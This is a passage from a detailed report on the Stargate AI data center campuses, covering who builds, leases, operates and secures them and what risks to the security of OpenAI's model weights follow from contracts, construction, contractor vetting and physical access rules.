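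OpenAI next puts the machines through acceptance testing, in which a customer typically runs demanding programs on new servers and sends back any that crash or run slowly. *Oracle Turns Up The AI Heat With Cloud Infrastructure Boom, Agentic Apps* (Kovar, 2026) reports that Oracle has cut the time this takes to 24 hours. OpenAI therefore gets its chips sooner but has less time to look for tampering. A longer test might not help much, because tests for speed and reliability can easily miss changes to a server's built-in software. To find such changes, OpenAI or Oracle would have to check the software itself.

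Once the servers are in use, the two companies share the work of a training run. On a large rented cluster it usually goes like this:

1. The customer's engineers submit a training program to a scheduler, which is software that assigns jobs to servers.
2. The chosen servers load the program, read the training data from storage and begin adjusting the model's weights.
3. At regular intervals the program saves a checkpoint, which includes a full copy of the weights at that moment.
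4. When a chip fails, the customer's software stops using that server and restarts the run from the latest checkpoint.
5. The provider's technicians repair the server, and the provider uses the control plane to test it and return it to the customer.

A customer that reserves a whole cluster often runs the scheduler itself, and OpenAI most likely does so at Abilene. Which experiment gets the chips is a research decision, and OpenAI has little reason to leave it to Oracle. Oracle can still see which servers are busy and how much power they use, so it could probably tell when a large training run was under way, though not what OpenAI was training.

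The checkpoints and the repairs matter most for security. Each checkpoint puts a complete copy of the model into storage, and if Oracle manages that storage, OpenAI has to rely on encryption to keep Oracle's administrators from reading it. Repairs bring Oracle's technicians to servers that may have held part of a model minutes earlier. With several hundred thousand GPUs on the campus, some parts are likely to fail every day, so Oracle's staff have a routine reason to handle the machines, which a dishonest technician could use as cover.

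OpenAI's engineers can do their part remotely. The company may also keep people in Abilene to help with acceptance tests and difficult faults, but both Stargate jobs that Data Center Dynamics described in early 2025 were planning roles. A few OpenAI employees on site could watch how Oracle handles the servers, but OpenAI would still depend on Oracle's technicians and control plane.

### How much of the campus is running

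The latest count that Oracle has confirmed is six of the eight buildings. Epoch AI has tracked the campus through satellite images, state filings and company statements:

| Date | Buildings in service | Power for the computers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late September 2025 | 1 | 103 megawatts | Satellite images and company statements |
| Late December 2025 | 2 | 206 megawatts | Satellite images and a state filing |
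| Late May 2026 | 4 | 412 megawatts | Estimate |
| September 10, 2026 | 6 | 618 megawatts | Oracle's statement to investors |
| November 1, 2026 | 8 | 824 megawatts | Estimate |

The first row differs from Crusoe's announcement, which described both first-phase buildings as live in September 2025. Oracle had counted only one a week earlier. Crusoe called the buildings "energized", so it may have meant that both had power, while Oracle was counting buildings with working computers.

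In September 2026 Magouyrk said that Oracle had "delivered" six buildings to the customer. Epoch AI takes this to mean that the chips were installed and ready to use, which is reasonable because Oracle supplies chips rather than buildings. Oracle gave no date for the last two. Epoch AI based its estimate for them on Building 8, which in March 2026 looked much as Building 3 had the previous September, when Building 3 seemed to need another seven months. But Epoch AI's own timeline puts Building 3 in service in late May, eight months after that September. The same comparison would then put Building 8 in service in late November. All eight buildings may therefore be running by now, but only six are certain.

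These power figures cover only the computers. The commonly quoted 1.2 gigawatts for Abilene also includes cooling and everything else on the site.

### The contract between Oracle and OpenAI

The best-known figures for OpenAI's business with Oracle mostly concern other sites. In July 2025 the two companies agreed to develop up to 4.5 gigawatts of capacity, which Oracle's fact sheet describes as additional to Abilene. OpenAI will pay Oracle $30 billion a year, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in *OpenAI Turns to Oracle for Compute*. *OpenAI, Oracle Show Off First Stargate Data Center in Texas* reports a larger commitment by OpenAI, to purchase $300 billion, and calls this a separate agreement. At $30 billion a year, $300 billion would take ten years to spend, so the payments may rise over time or the two figures may cover different things.

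The $30 billion and $300 billion figures don't show what OpenAI pays for Abilene or how long it has promised to stay. Oracle has leased the buildings for 15 years and would have to find another customer if OpenAI left sooner. The companies' decision in early 2026 not to expand the campus doesn't seem to have affected the contract. A source told Reuters in March that OpenAI's existing agreements with Oracle had not changed.

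Other contract terms matter more for security than the price. A contract like this could limit which Oracle employees may log in to the servers, let OpenAI inspect Oracle's records of who did, and require Oracle to destroy failed drives on site. It could also set a deadline for Oracle to report break-ins to OpenAI. Without such terms, OpenAI would have to rely on Oracle's ordinary practices and whatever Oracle chose to tell it.

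Oracle has a strong commercial reason to agree to strict terms. It reported $664 billion of contracted future revenue in September 2026, according to Constellation Research. If most of OpenAI's $300 billion is still to come, OpenAI accounts for nearly half of that total. But OpenAI can't easily threaten to leave, because it would need to find several hundred thousand GPUs elsewhere, in buildings with enough power to run them, and few companies could provide those at short notice.

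## How the roles change at later Stargate sites

OpenAI gets computing power at its later American sites in one of two ways. In Shackelford County, Texas, and in New Mexico, Wisconsin and Michigan, Oracle leases the buildings and supplies the computers, as it does at Abilene, but other companies build and own the sites. In Milam County, Texas, and Pike County, Ohio, OpenAI itself leases the buildings from SoftBank's SB Energy and has to arrange the servers separately.

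The table also includes a campus in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and an extension at Abilene that OpenAI gave up and Microsoft took. It mostly records plans, because much of this capacity is still under construction. "Expected" marks a role inferred from a company's usual business or from a similar site.

| Site | Builder | Landlord | Facility operator | Compute operator | Chip owner | Compute customer |
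|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | Vantage | Vantage (expected) | Oracle | Oracle (expected) | OpenAI |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK and BorderPlex | STACK and BorderPlex (expected) | STACK (expected) | Oracle | Oracle | OpenAI |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | Vantage | Vantage (expected) | Oracle | Oracle (expected) | OpenAI |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | Related Digital (expected) | Not disclosed | Oracle | Oracle (expected) | OpenAI |
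| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | SB Energy | SB Energy | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | OpenAI |
| Pike County, Ohio | SB Energy | SB Energy | SB Energy | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | OpenAI |
| Abilene extension | Crusoe | Crusoe (expected) | Crusoe (expected) | Microsoft (expected) | Not disclosed | Microsoft |
| Abu Dhabi, UAE | G42 | G42 | Not disclosed | OpenAI and Oracle | Not disclosed | OpenAI |

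### Oracle with other landlords

The four Oracle campuses in the table are part of Oracle and OpenAI's 4.5-gigawatt agreement. Oracle's role is much the same as at Abilene, so OpenAI mainly has to reassess the landlord at each site.

Vantage Data Centers announced its $25 billion Shackelford County campus in August 2025 and its Port Washington campus two months later. It has leased buildings to cloud companies for more than a decade, so it has long practice in looking after buildings full of other companies' computers. Unlike Crusoe, it doesn't run a cloud business, so its technicians have less reason to know how AI servers work. But the same Vantage managers, contractors and building software may serve both campuses. If so, an intruder in Vantage's systems might be able to reach the facility networks at two Stargate sites, depending on how well Vantage separates them.

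STACK Infrastructure, which is developing the New Mexico campus with BorderPlex Digital Assets, belongs to funds managed by Blue Owl, which is also a part-owner of the Abilene buildings. In September 2025, Doña Ana County approved up to $165 billion of industrial revenue bonds for the New Mexico project. Under such bonds in New Mexico, the local government usually takes title to the property and leases it back to the developer, which reduces the developer's property tax. The county could therefore hold legal title while the developers keep a landlord's practical powers.

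The Michigan developer, Related Digital, is part of a real estate group and has a shorter record in data centers than Vantage or STACK. The *Financial Times* reported in December 2025 that Blue Owl had decided not to finance the roughly $10 billion project. Related Digital had to raise the money elsewhere, so some of the campus's eventual backers were probably not involved when Oracle and OpenAI chose the site.

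Oracle operates the servers at five campuses, including Abilene, so OpenAI can check one company's practices and apply what it learns at all five. A weakness in how Oracle screens its staff or manages its servers could also recur at all five, while a careless landlord affects only its own sites.

### SoftBank becomes a landlord

SoftBank was supposed to be Stargate's financier when the program began. By January 2026 it had become a landlord through SB Energy, which it controls. SB Energy started in 2019 as a renewable energy developer and turned to AI only in 2025, when it bought Studio 151, a data center construction and operations firm, according to Latitude Media. It has built large solar farms, but it had no data center in operation when it updated its prospectus on November 19, 2026, according to Quartr's *SB Energy (SBE) investor relations material* (2026), a summary of that filing.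 (A prospectus is the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public.)

SoftBank may also acquire an interest in Vantage, the landlord at two of the Oracle sites. In December 2025 it agreed to buy DigitalBridge, an investment firm whose funds hold a large stake in Vantage.

OpenAI signed its Milam County lease in January 2026 for 1.2 gigawatts. SB Energy's November filing lists 753 megawatts there, which covers only the computers. The larger number probably includes cooling and other uses, though that may not explain the whole gap. At SB Energy's smaller site in Austin, the data center draws 70 megawatts to run 50 megawatts of computers, according to Milbank (2026), a law firm that worked on its financing. That is 1.4 times the computers' power, whereas the Milam County figures imply about 1.6 times. Other possible explanations are that OpenAI reduced its lease or that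 the 1.2 gigawatts describes the site's power supply.

The Ohio campus, called PORTS-Pike, is far larger. OpenAI (2026) announced in August that it would lease about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity there for 20 years. It expects the first 800 megawatts to be available in 2028 and construction to continue through 2032. OpenAI starts paying for each part only when SB Energy completes it, so SB Energy and its lenders carry most of the risk of delay.

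That risk is considerable because the campus needs new power plants and transmission lines after the first 800 megawatts. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* reports that Ohio's environmental regulator found a water-quality application incomplete, and that the first gas plant would supply only about 2 of the planned 9.2 gigawatts of gas power. The US Department of Energy is also a landowner there, somewhat as Lancium is at Abilene, because the campus extends onto the grounds of a former uranium enrichment plant that the department controls.

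The Ohio "lease" is a set of 17 leases. Nvidia has guaranteed nine phases totaling 4.25 gigawatts, or about 470 megawatts each, and 17 phases of that size would come to 8 gigawatts, so each lease probably covers one phase. If OpenAI ran short of money, it could lose some parts of the campus and keep others, with a new tenant as its neighbor.

The customer for SB Energy's third campus, in Austin, is SoftBank, not OpenAI, according to SB Energy's prospectus, which Renaissance Capital's *SB Energy* quotes. SiliconANGLE's *SoftBank's SB Energy AI infrastructure unit files to go public* (2026) mistakenly counts the campus as one of OpenAI's. Haaland's *SEC filings show that SB Energy is constructing a data center* (2026) reports that a SoftBank affiliate will pay about $2.5 billion in rent over 15 years. It also reports that SB Energy's spokesperson repeatedly described the site to the local newspaper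 as a research and development center, while the prospectus calls it a data center dozens of times. Investors can sue SB Energy over false statements in a prospectus, so its filings are better evidence of what it will do at a site than its remarks to the press.

### What SB Energy will operate

OpenAI and Nvidia both announced that SB Energy would "build, own and operate" the Ohio data center. But according to Renaissance Capital's excerpt of the prospectus, SB Energy owns and operates power plants and only "plan[s] to operate" data centers.

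According to Quartr's summary of the prospectus, SB Energy delivers everything "through the rack", and its customers provide the servers and chips. So SB Energy will supply the building, power, cooling and metal racks. In the terms used for Abilene, that makes it the facility operator but not the compute operator.

The two accounts of who operates the Milam County site would be consistent if the work were divided the same way there, with SB Energy running the facility and OpenAI running the computers or hiring someone to run them.

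SB Energy expects to earn money from service level agreements as well as rent. Under these agreements, a data center landlord typically promises to keep the power on and the temperature within a set range, and pays the tenant if it fails. SB Energy's technicians would therefore have to respond quickly to a failed pump or power unit at any hour, and they would work close to the servers because the company's equipment extends to the racks. In Ohio, liquid will probably run to the chips, as it does at Abilene. OpenAI has described the Ohio cooling as "air-cooled", which refers to how the building gets rid of its heat, but the system still circulates water in a closed loop.

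The Austin lease is triple-net, so the tenant, SoftBank's affiliate, pays the running costs, but it may be paying for work that SB Energy does. Milbank calls the data center "turnkey", meaning that the landlord delivers it ready for use, and SB Energy's prospectus describes an internal business that provides "operations management services" to its own projects. The Ohio and Milam County leases could follow the same model, but their terms on running costs don't appear to be public.

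SB Energy hasn't hired most of the people who will do this work. Renaissance Capital lists 223 employees for the whole company, while OpenAI expects the Ohio site alone to create 2,500 long-term operating jobs. Some of those jobs will be with contractors or with whoever runs the servers. For now, OpenAI can judge only SB Energy's plans for vetting and supervising staff, not how well it carries them out.

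### Who will own and run the servers

At Abilene, OpenAI gets the building and the computers through one contract with Oracle. An SB Energy lease provides only the building, so OpenAI has to obtain the chips separately. It needs hundreds of thousands for Milam County, and several million for Ohio if future chips use about as much power as those at Abilene.

A customer can "provide" servers without owning them. OpenAI's capital spending in early 2026 was far too small to suggest it was buying chips on this scale. It could later borrow money to buy them, rent them from a finance company, or hire a cloud company such as Oracle to supply its own. Nvidia could also keep ownership of some chips and charge OpenAI to use them.

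The parties have at least prepared for Nvidia to own some of the equipment. With its August quarterly report, Nvidia (2026) published a partly redacted template of the guarantee it is giving SB Energy. Under a section on Nvidia-owned equipment inside the building, OpenAI must pay for the equipment if it is lost or damaged, SB Energy gives up any claim to it, and Nvidia may enter after giving notice to inspect or repossess it. Lawyers often provide for possibilities that never arise, so this section doesn't establish that Nvidia will own chips in Ohio. If Nvidia repossessed servers, their drives and memory could hold OpenAI's data, and OpenAI would need to wipe them before they left.

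Nvidia will supply the technology regardless of who owns the servers. The template requires the site to use Nvidia's designs for at least 20 years, and Nvidia (2026) announced that it would provide the GPUs, processors and networking. OpenAI therefore cannot protect itself by using a mix of suppliers. A serious flaw in Nvidia's network equipment or built-in software could affect the whole campus at once.

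No company has announced who will be the compute operator at either site. OpenAI said in August that it and Nvidia are working together on "design, testing, and commissioning", and that they plan to publish what they learn about keeping very large clusters running. OpenAI didn't mention Oracle in describing this work. This is weak evidence that OpenAI intends to run the servers itself, perhaps with help from Nvidia's engineers.

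If OpenAI runs the servers itself at later sites, no outside cloud company's administrators would control the machines that hold its model weights. OpenAI would decide who could log in, keep its own records of what they did, and replace failed drives under its own rules. It would also have to do work that Oracle has done for years, including hiring technicians for every shift and keeping the management software free of known flaws. OpenAI is new to this work and could easily make mistakes that Oracle learned to avoid long ago. Whether its weights would be safer depends on how well it builds that team and how good Oracle's security is.

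### What OpenAI's own building design changes

OpenAI has more influence over the buildings at its SB Energy sites than it had at Abilene. In January 2026, OpenAI and SoftBank partnered with SB Energy to build data centers to OpenAI's design (OpenAI, 2026).

A tenant that designs its own building can solve some security problems before construction starts. It can put pumps, valves and filters in a corridor outside the data hall, so that cooling technicians rarely need to go near the servers. It can keep the facility network physically separate from the cluster network and run cables through spaces that only its own staff can open. It can also leave room at the entrance for searching people and equipment. All of these changes are expensive to make in a finished building. OpenAI hasn't published its design, so we don't know which of these measures it includes.

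Even a good design can be compromised during construction. SB Energy's contractors will install the walls, pipes and wiring, and OpenAI would need its own inspectors to catch a hidden device or an extra cable. Many of those contractors will need copies of the drawings, which could show an intruder where the cables run and which doors matter for security. The partnership isn't exclusive, so OpenAI can use other builders and SB Energy can build for other customers, possibly using what it has learned from OpenAI's projects.

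OpenAI has less freedom in Ohio, where the buildings must suit Nvidia's technology. According to Data Center Frontier, Nvidia plans the chips, network, power and cooling together, instead of letting a developer build a standard shell that the tenant fills as it likes. OpenAI can still choose where to put the doors and walls, but it will probably have to follow Nvidia's requirements for much of what goes inside.

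### OpenAI as a shareholder in its landlord

OpenAI, SoftBank and Nvidia have all invested in SB Energy, and all three also do business with it:

| Investor | Stake in SB Energy | Other dealings |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | Controls the company; invested $500 million in January 2026 | Tenant in Austin; shareholder in OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Invested $500 million in January 2026; holds warrants worth $5.5 billion | Tenant in Milam County and Pike County |
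| Nvidia | $3 billion in two private share deals | Chip supplier and guarantor in Pike County; shareholder in OpenAI |
| Ares | $800 million of preferred shares | None announced |

The warrants are the largest part of OpenAI's stake. A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a price set in advance, so its value rises with the share price. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's SB Energy Warrants Are Valued at $5.5 Billion* (2026) reports that SB Energy gave OpenAI about 4 million warrants as part of the package that persuaded it to become the main tenant in Milam County. Their estimated value rose from $3.6 billion in January 2026 to $5.5 billion at the end of June. w.media reports that SB Energy will treat their cost as a discount on OpenAI's rent. SB Energy was reportedly seeking a valuation of more than $50 billion, at which the warrants would be worth up to about a tenth of the company.

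SB Energy warned in its prospectus that it is "substantially dependent on OpenAI". According to the November filing, the two OpenAI sites make up more than 99 percent of its contracted data center capacity. SB Energy has also agreed to become a large customer of OpenAI and to give its employees ChatGPT.

This dependence should help OpenAI get the security terms it wants. A landlord with one important customer has good reason to accept strict rules about guards, background checks and visitors, and OpenAI can negotiate them directly rather than through Oracle. As a shareholder, OpenAI may also hear about problems at SB Energy sooner than an ordinary tenant would. But none of this lets OpenAI give orders to SB Energy's technicians, and SoftBank still controls the company.

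The investments also weaken OpenAI's incentive to enforce those terms. If OpenAI accused SB Energy of letting an intruder into a data center, SB Energy's shares would probably fall, and so would the value of OpenAI's warrants. SoftBank would lose on its shares in SB Energy and perhaps on those in OpenAI too. All three companies would have a financial reason to settle quietly, and other customers, investors and governments might learn about the problem late. OpenAI's much larger interest in protecting its models may well outweigh this financial interest. But everyone else would find outside inspectors with no stake in SB Energy more convincing than its shareholders.

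SB Energy is not yet publicly traded. It publicly filed to list its shares on the Nasdaq at the start of September 2026 and reportedly hoped to raise $5 billion to $7 billion. It later considered waiting until December or the following year, according to The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO*, and it was still private when it updated its prospectus in November. OpenAI can't use one batch of its warrants until SB Energy prices the offering, and half of Nvidia's $3 billion is a share purchase tied to the same event.

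### Nvidia's guarantee and its right to take over the lease

Lenders may hesitate to finance a campus whose only tenant is OpenAI, which still loses money. Nvidia has therefore promised to cover some of SB Energy's losses if OpenAI can't pay, up to $105 billion for the first 4.25 gigawatts. Press reports in July had suggested a figure as high as $250 billion, and Nvidia's shares fell about 4.5 percent during the day on worries about circular financing, according to Fortune (2026). Here, that means Nvidia supports a customer's spending on Nvidia's own chips.

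Nvidia doesn't pay the $105 billion up front and may never pay any of it. The guarantee works like this:

1. SB Energy completes a phase, OpenAI's lease for it begins, and Nvidia's guarantee for that phase takes effect.
2. OpenAI becomes insolvent or misses required payments, and SB Energy intends to end the lease.
3. SB Energy must first notify Nvidia, which can fix the default by paying what OpenAI owes.
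4. If the default continues, Nvidia can take over the lease, name another company to do so, have SB Energy look for a new tenant or a buyer, or let the lease end. It can also put off the choice for up to a year if it keeps making certain payments.
5. If a new tenant or buyer pays less than a guaranteed minimum value, Nvidia covers the difference. Data Center Frontier reports that OpenAI has agreed to pay Nvidia back.

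The amount at risk under the guarantee grows as SB Energy completes phases and shrinks over each 20-year lease. The guarantee ends early if OpenAI earns a good enough credit rating. Nvidia can choose whether to extend it to the remaining 3.8 gigawatts or so. If it doesn't, OpenAI would have to find another guarantor.

The right to take over the lease matters most for security. If Nvidia used it, Nvidia or a company of its choice would replace OpenAI as the building tenant, possibly on short notice. That company could be a cloud provider or one of OpenAI's competitors. The new tenant would not gain a right to OpenAI's models, but OpenAI would have to remove or erase everything on the servers during a financial crisis, when some of its security staff might already have left. Encryption would help if OpenAI kept the keys elsewhere and someone was still responsible for destroying them.

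Nvidia has some control over the lease even if OpenAI always pays. Under the template, OpenAI and SB Energy can't amend the lease without Nvidia's written consent, so OpenAI would need Nvidia's agreement to add stricter entry rules later. Nvidia would have little reason to refuse, since a theft at the campus would hurt its own investment, but getting its consent could delay an urgent change. OpenAI and SB Energy could avoid this by putting detailed security rules in a separate document that they can revise themselves.

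### The Abilene extension that went to Microsoft

OpenAI and Oracle planned to extend the Abilene campus but dropped the idea in early 2026. Bloomberg reported in March that the talks had stalled over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. Microsoft leased the new buildings from Crusoe instead.

Under an earlier plan, Microsoft would have been the intermediary between Oracle and OpenAI at the original campus. At the extension, Microsoft deals directly with Crusoe, and neither Oracle nor OpenAI has an announced role. The extension is no longer a Stargate site, though it shares its land and builder with the Stargate buildings next door.

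OpenAI's models might still end up running in the buildings it declined to take, on servers that Microsoft controls, because Microsoft can choose which of its data centers to use for the Azure services that OpenAI has agreed to buy. There is no public sign that Microsoft plans this, and it has plenty of other data centers. Still, the list of Stargate sites is a poor guide to where OpenAI's weights are, because OpenAI also buys computing power under contracts that don't name a building.

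### A foreign landlord in Abu Dhabi

Stargate UAE, announced in May 2025, is a planned 1-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. G42, an Emirati AI company, is building the site, and OpenAI and Oracle plan to operate it. As at Abilene, it is unclear how they divide the work. Oracle would most likely manage the servers and OpenAI would run its programs on them, but the partners didn't specify this in the announcement or say who would own the chips.

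The landlord is a more serious concern in Abu Dhabi than in Texas. G42 develops its own AI models, so it could have a use for stolen weights, unlike a company such as Vantage. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser, which ties G42 closely to a government with intelligence services. An American landlord that entered a data hall without permission would breach its lease, and its tenant could sue. In Abu Dhabi, the authorities could enter under local law regardless of the lease, and OpenAI might have little chance of stopping them.

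The UAE also has a strong reason to keep its partners' trust. It needs American export licenses for advanced chips, and a proven theft could end its supply. The Abu Dhabi investor MGX has invested in OpenAI and would suffer if OpenAI lost its lead. These incentives make an open seizure unlikely. They do less to deter secret copying, because the UAE would lose its licenses only if someone discovered the theft and traced it to the UAE.

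OpenAI can reduce the risk by limiting what it runs in Abu Dhabi. If it uses the site only to answer requests with models it has already released, a thief could still take those models' weights but would learn less about its training methods or its next model. OpenAI could also limit the site to smaller models, but it would then have to offer customers in the region a weaker service or send their harder requests to data centers elsewhere.

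## Who controls physical access to the machines

To touch a server at Abilene, a person has to get onto the campus, into a building, into a server hall and into a rack. Removing or destroying a part takes further permission. Oracle most likely controls everything from the door of a finished building inward, while Crusoe probably decides who enters the areas still under construction. The evidence for Oracle's guards and door systems is good, but there is almost none about what happens to used storage drives, which could hold copies of OpenAI's models.

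### Who holds each power at Abilene

| Power | Likely holder | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Admit people to the campus | Crusoe for construction areas, Oracle for finished ones | Inferred; the operator of the outer gates is undisclosed |
| Admit people to a finished building | Oracle | Job postings describe its guards and door systems |
| Admit people to a server hall | Oracle | Inferred from the postings and Oracle's general rules |
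| Open a rack | Oracle | Job postings describe its technicians; OpenAI's say is unknown |
| Remove hardware | Oracle | Inferred, because Oracle owns the chips |
| Destroy hardware | Oracle or a contractor it hires | Inferred; the method is unknown |

Oracle began recruiting security staff for Abilene before it had any servers there. In November 2024 it advertised for a manager to lead an on-site team that would maintain and repair security equipment (Oracle, *Security Manager, Data Center Physical Security Systems*, 2024). Two months later, the guard company Securitas was hiring people in Abilene to patrol "Oracle owned property" (*Data Center Security Officers*, 2025). Oracle isn't known to own any of the buildings, so the phrase probably means property that Oracle occupies.

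Later postings describe a wider role for Oracle. Oracle's *Director, Hyperscale Data Center Security Operations* (2026) describes a job managing guard companies, investigating incidents and working with outside auditors. In another posting, Oracle sought a director in Abilene to be responsible for door controls, cameras, intrusion alarms, biometric readers and key management. Some of these jobs may still be vacant, but a company that relied on its landlord's security would have little reason to advertise them. The Abilene director would also support Oracle's other very large sites. If those sites share one door-control system, an intruder who broke into that system might be able to unlock buildings at several Stargate campuses.

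Crusoe has advertised for some of the same duties. Its head of physical security would manage guards at "all campuses" and control entry to server halls, according to Crusoe's *Director of Physical Security & Compliance* (2026). But that posting covers the whole company, including sites where Crusoe runs its own cloud and needs to control the server halls. Oracle's postings name Abilene, so they are better evidence of who guards the halls there. At Abilene, Crusoe's director would probably oversee security for the construction areas, the gas plant and any equipment that Crusoe's technicians maintain.

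It is less clear who controls the outer gates. In spring 2026 Salute, a data center services company, advertised for guards in Abilene to patrol a construction site and control its gates, but the job ad, *Data Center Construction Security Officer*, doesn't name the campus or the client. Builders normally hire the guards for their own construction sites, so Crusoe or one of its lead contractors probably controls Stargate's outer gates. Lancium owns the land and might control some of the shared roads.

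Both Crusoe and Oracle bring in visitors. Crusoe says its workplace manager at Abilene arranges badges for new employees and hosts client walkthroughs and VIP tours. Those badges may open only Crusoe's offices. An Oracle executive showed reporters around the project on September 23, 2025, when OpenAI was already using at least one building.

### Oracle's rules for its doors

Oracle's general rules, set out in its *Physical and Environmental Security*, require visitors to register and stay with an Oracle escort. Employees who leave the company must return their badges and keys, and Oracle deactivates the badges.

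Oracle's *Access Control* sets more detailed requirements for space Oracle occupies in other companies' data centers. It calls for at least three layers of security on the way in and two forms of identification at each door, preferably a badge and a biometric check such as a fingerprint scan. These rules also cover storage rooms and the loading dock, so a person shouldn't be able to avoid the checks by arriving with a delivery. If the biometric reader is unavailable, staff may temporarily use a badge and a PIN, which is weaker because an employee can give both to someone else.

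Oracle's *Security*, part of the same guide, requires guards to be on duty around the clock, have no other duties and aim to reach an alarm within 15 minutes. Someone already at a rack could pull out a drive and leave the hall in that time. Guards searching people at the exits would be more likely to stop that theft than guards responding to an alarm.

The guide requires keeping at least 90 days of camera footage and three months of entry records. Under Oracle's general policy, the period can be as short as 30 days at some facilities. If a stolen model turned up abroad six months after the theft, investigators might have no footage to examine. Oracle also doesn't seem to use facial recognition to spot intruders at Abilene, since its privacy policy for facilities limits that technology to California.

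OpenAI may have some say over who enters. The guide requires access to follow "the customer's contracted access policy". "Customer" could mean Oracle, as the customer of a building's owner, or a company that buys computing power from Oracle, such as OpenAI. If it means the latter, OpenAI could have used its contract to restrict which Oracle employees enter the halls.

Oracle has not published how it applies these rules at Abilene, but it seems to take on similar duties under other landlords. In August 2026, it advertised for a *Principal Security Operations Manager* to oversee contracted guards on site in Shackelford County, where Vantage owns the buildings.

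### What an audit could establish

Customers usually check a data center's security by reading an outside auditor's report. The best known is SOC 2, an accounting firm's report on a company's security controls. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls are suitably designed on a given date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and companies that meet it can be certified.

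Oracle's security director at Abilene works with auditors on both, but no audit report specific to the campus appears to be public. SOC 2 reports normally go only to customers who agree to keep them confidential, so OpenAI may have one. Souders mentions regular third-party audits at Abilene, but in a post about worker safety.

Even a favorable audit report could leave gaps. Auditors usually test a sample of records, such as 25 badge requests out of several thousand. They can also exclude a subcontractor's controls from the report, so OpenAI would need to check whether Oracle's report covers the parts of the campus that Crusoe runs. Oracle evaluates the companies that house its servers partly by reading their SOC 2 and ISO 27001 documents. OpenAI could therefore be relying on Oracle's auditor while Oracle relies on Crusoe's.

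The campus has also grown faster than auditors usually work, so an audit report covering the first half of 2026 would contain little about the newest halls.

### Working servers beside a construction site

OpenAI started using the campus while most of it was still a building site. In September 2025, more than 5,600 construction workers worked there every day, according to Crusoe's *An inside look at the Abilene AI data center* (2025). In March 2026, Crusoe had finished two buildings and was still working on the other six, according to O'Brien's *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want* (2026). In June, when about four buildings were in service, Souders wrote of "up to 9,000 workers onsite to date".

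That number is more likely to be the most workers on any one day than the total since construction began. Souders also counted nearly 20 million hours of work. If only 9,000 people had done all of it, each would have worked about 2,200 hours, or 44 weeks at 50 hours a week. Glaziers, roofers and many other trades rarely stay on a site that long, so considerably more than 9,000 people have probably worked on the campus at some point. However, *Broken Bones, Lawsuits, and NDAs* (Chow, 2026), an investigation for Time, seems to treat a similar Oracle figure of 8,000 as the total.

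Developers normally put a fence around each finished building and give construction traffic its own gates and roads. Workers' badges admit them only to the areas where they work. At handover, the builder finishes the permanent doors and cameras and collects the temporary keys. The new occupant then searches the building, changes the locks and starts its own list of people who may enter. Crusoe employs someone to manage fences, gates, cameras and door controls through handover and check them against the customer's requirements, according to Crusoe's *Security Program Manager*.

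The handover is a weak point. In May 2026 Oracle was looking for a manager in Abilene to run the center where its staff monitor alarms. Oracle's job posting, *Physical Security Operations Manager* (2026), warns that temporary systems and frequent handoffs during construction create "elevated risk and high alarm volume". Construction dust can trigger detectors, and workers carrying equipment may prop doors open. Guards who deal with false alarms all day may be slow to recognize a real one. The posting describes risks the manager should reduce and isn't evidence that anyone has broken in.

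Some construction workers also have to return to finished buildings, where they may need to fix defects under warranty or connect shared pipes and cables to the next building. A fence won't keep them out, because they have a legitimate reason to pass it. Oracle would need to escort them and check that they work only on the equipment named in the work order.

Pressure to finish quickly makes these precautions harder to maintain. Chow reports that after glass panels broke a worker's leg in 2025, a subcontractor told the federal workplace safety agency that its employees "were in a rush to complete the project". The same haste can lead people to neglect security procedures.

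### How contractors are vetted

Employers on the Abilene site must verify that their workers may legally work in the United States, according to Souders. This check of identity documents doesn't reveal a criminal record or a connection to a foreign intelligence service. Data center owners often require criminal background checks, and stricter ones for people who will work near servers unescorted. Oracle and Crusoe don't appear to have published their requirements for Abilene.

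Each employer usually vets its own workers and relies on its subcontractors to vet theirs. Chow found a "complicated web" of contractors at Stargate, so Oracle may be several contracts away from the company that checked a particular electrician. Delivery drivers are even harder to vet because many come only briefly. One driver has sued DPR Construction, a lead contractor, over an injury she says she suffered while delivering concrete in October 2025, after OpenAI had begun using the campus. DPR denies her allegations.

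An electrician told Chow that some workers on the site were undocumented and too frightened to complain about conditions. Crusoe replied that it "only hires employees authorized to work in the United States", which doesn't cover people hired by its subcontractors. Being undocumented doesn't make someone a security threat, but if the electrician is right, some employers failed to check their workers' documents properly, and a spy with false papers could get hired the same way. Workers who fear losing their jobs may also be reluctant to report a stranger or a damaged lock.

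Many workers sign non-disclosure agreements, which are common in construction and AI infrastructure. These agreements can discourage workers from publishing a photograph of a door or cable route, but they can't be relied on, because some of the workers who spoke to Chow had signed one.

Oracle's records of workers at another Stargate site, in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, are incomplete. As of June 30, 2026, Oracle could identify only 404 of the 2,105 construction workers there as New Mexico residents and couldn't establish where most of the others lived, according to Searchlight New Mexico. Oracle was answering a question about local hiring, and its contractors may have had the missing addresses. But to investigate a theft at the site, Oracle would probably first have to collect records from many companies.

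### Microsoft's buildings next door

Construction beside the Stargate halls will continue after Crusoe finishes the last of Oracle's eight buildings, because Crusoe is also developing two buildings for Microsoft on the same tract. Epoch AI projects that Microsoft's buildings will have 672 megawatts of power for computers by late 2027. Some contractors may move between the two jobs. A worker who has left the Stargate project could still have a badge that someone forgot to cancel, or know which gate is usually busy.

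Microsoft itself has little reason to steal OpenAI's weights because it already has rights to use OpenAI's models. Its general data center rules are also fairly strict. Microsoft says that guards check visitors' identification, escorts accompany them, and any temporary badge a visitor takes home expires within 24 hours. Those rules protect Microsoft's halls but don't keep its construction workers out of Oracle's. Oracle depends on its own fences for that, and on Crusoe keeping the two workforces apart. Neither company appears to have disclosed whether they share gates or roads.

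Oracle considers neighboring facilities when it evaluates a possible data center site. But it committed to Abilene well before Microsoft took over the extension in 2026, so it couldn't have considered Microsoft as a neighbor when it chose the site.

### What happens when a server fails

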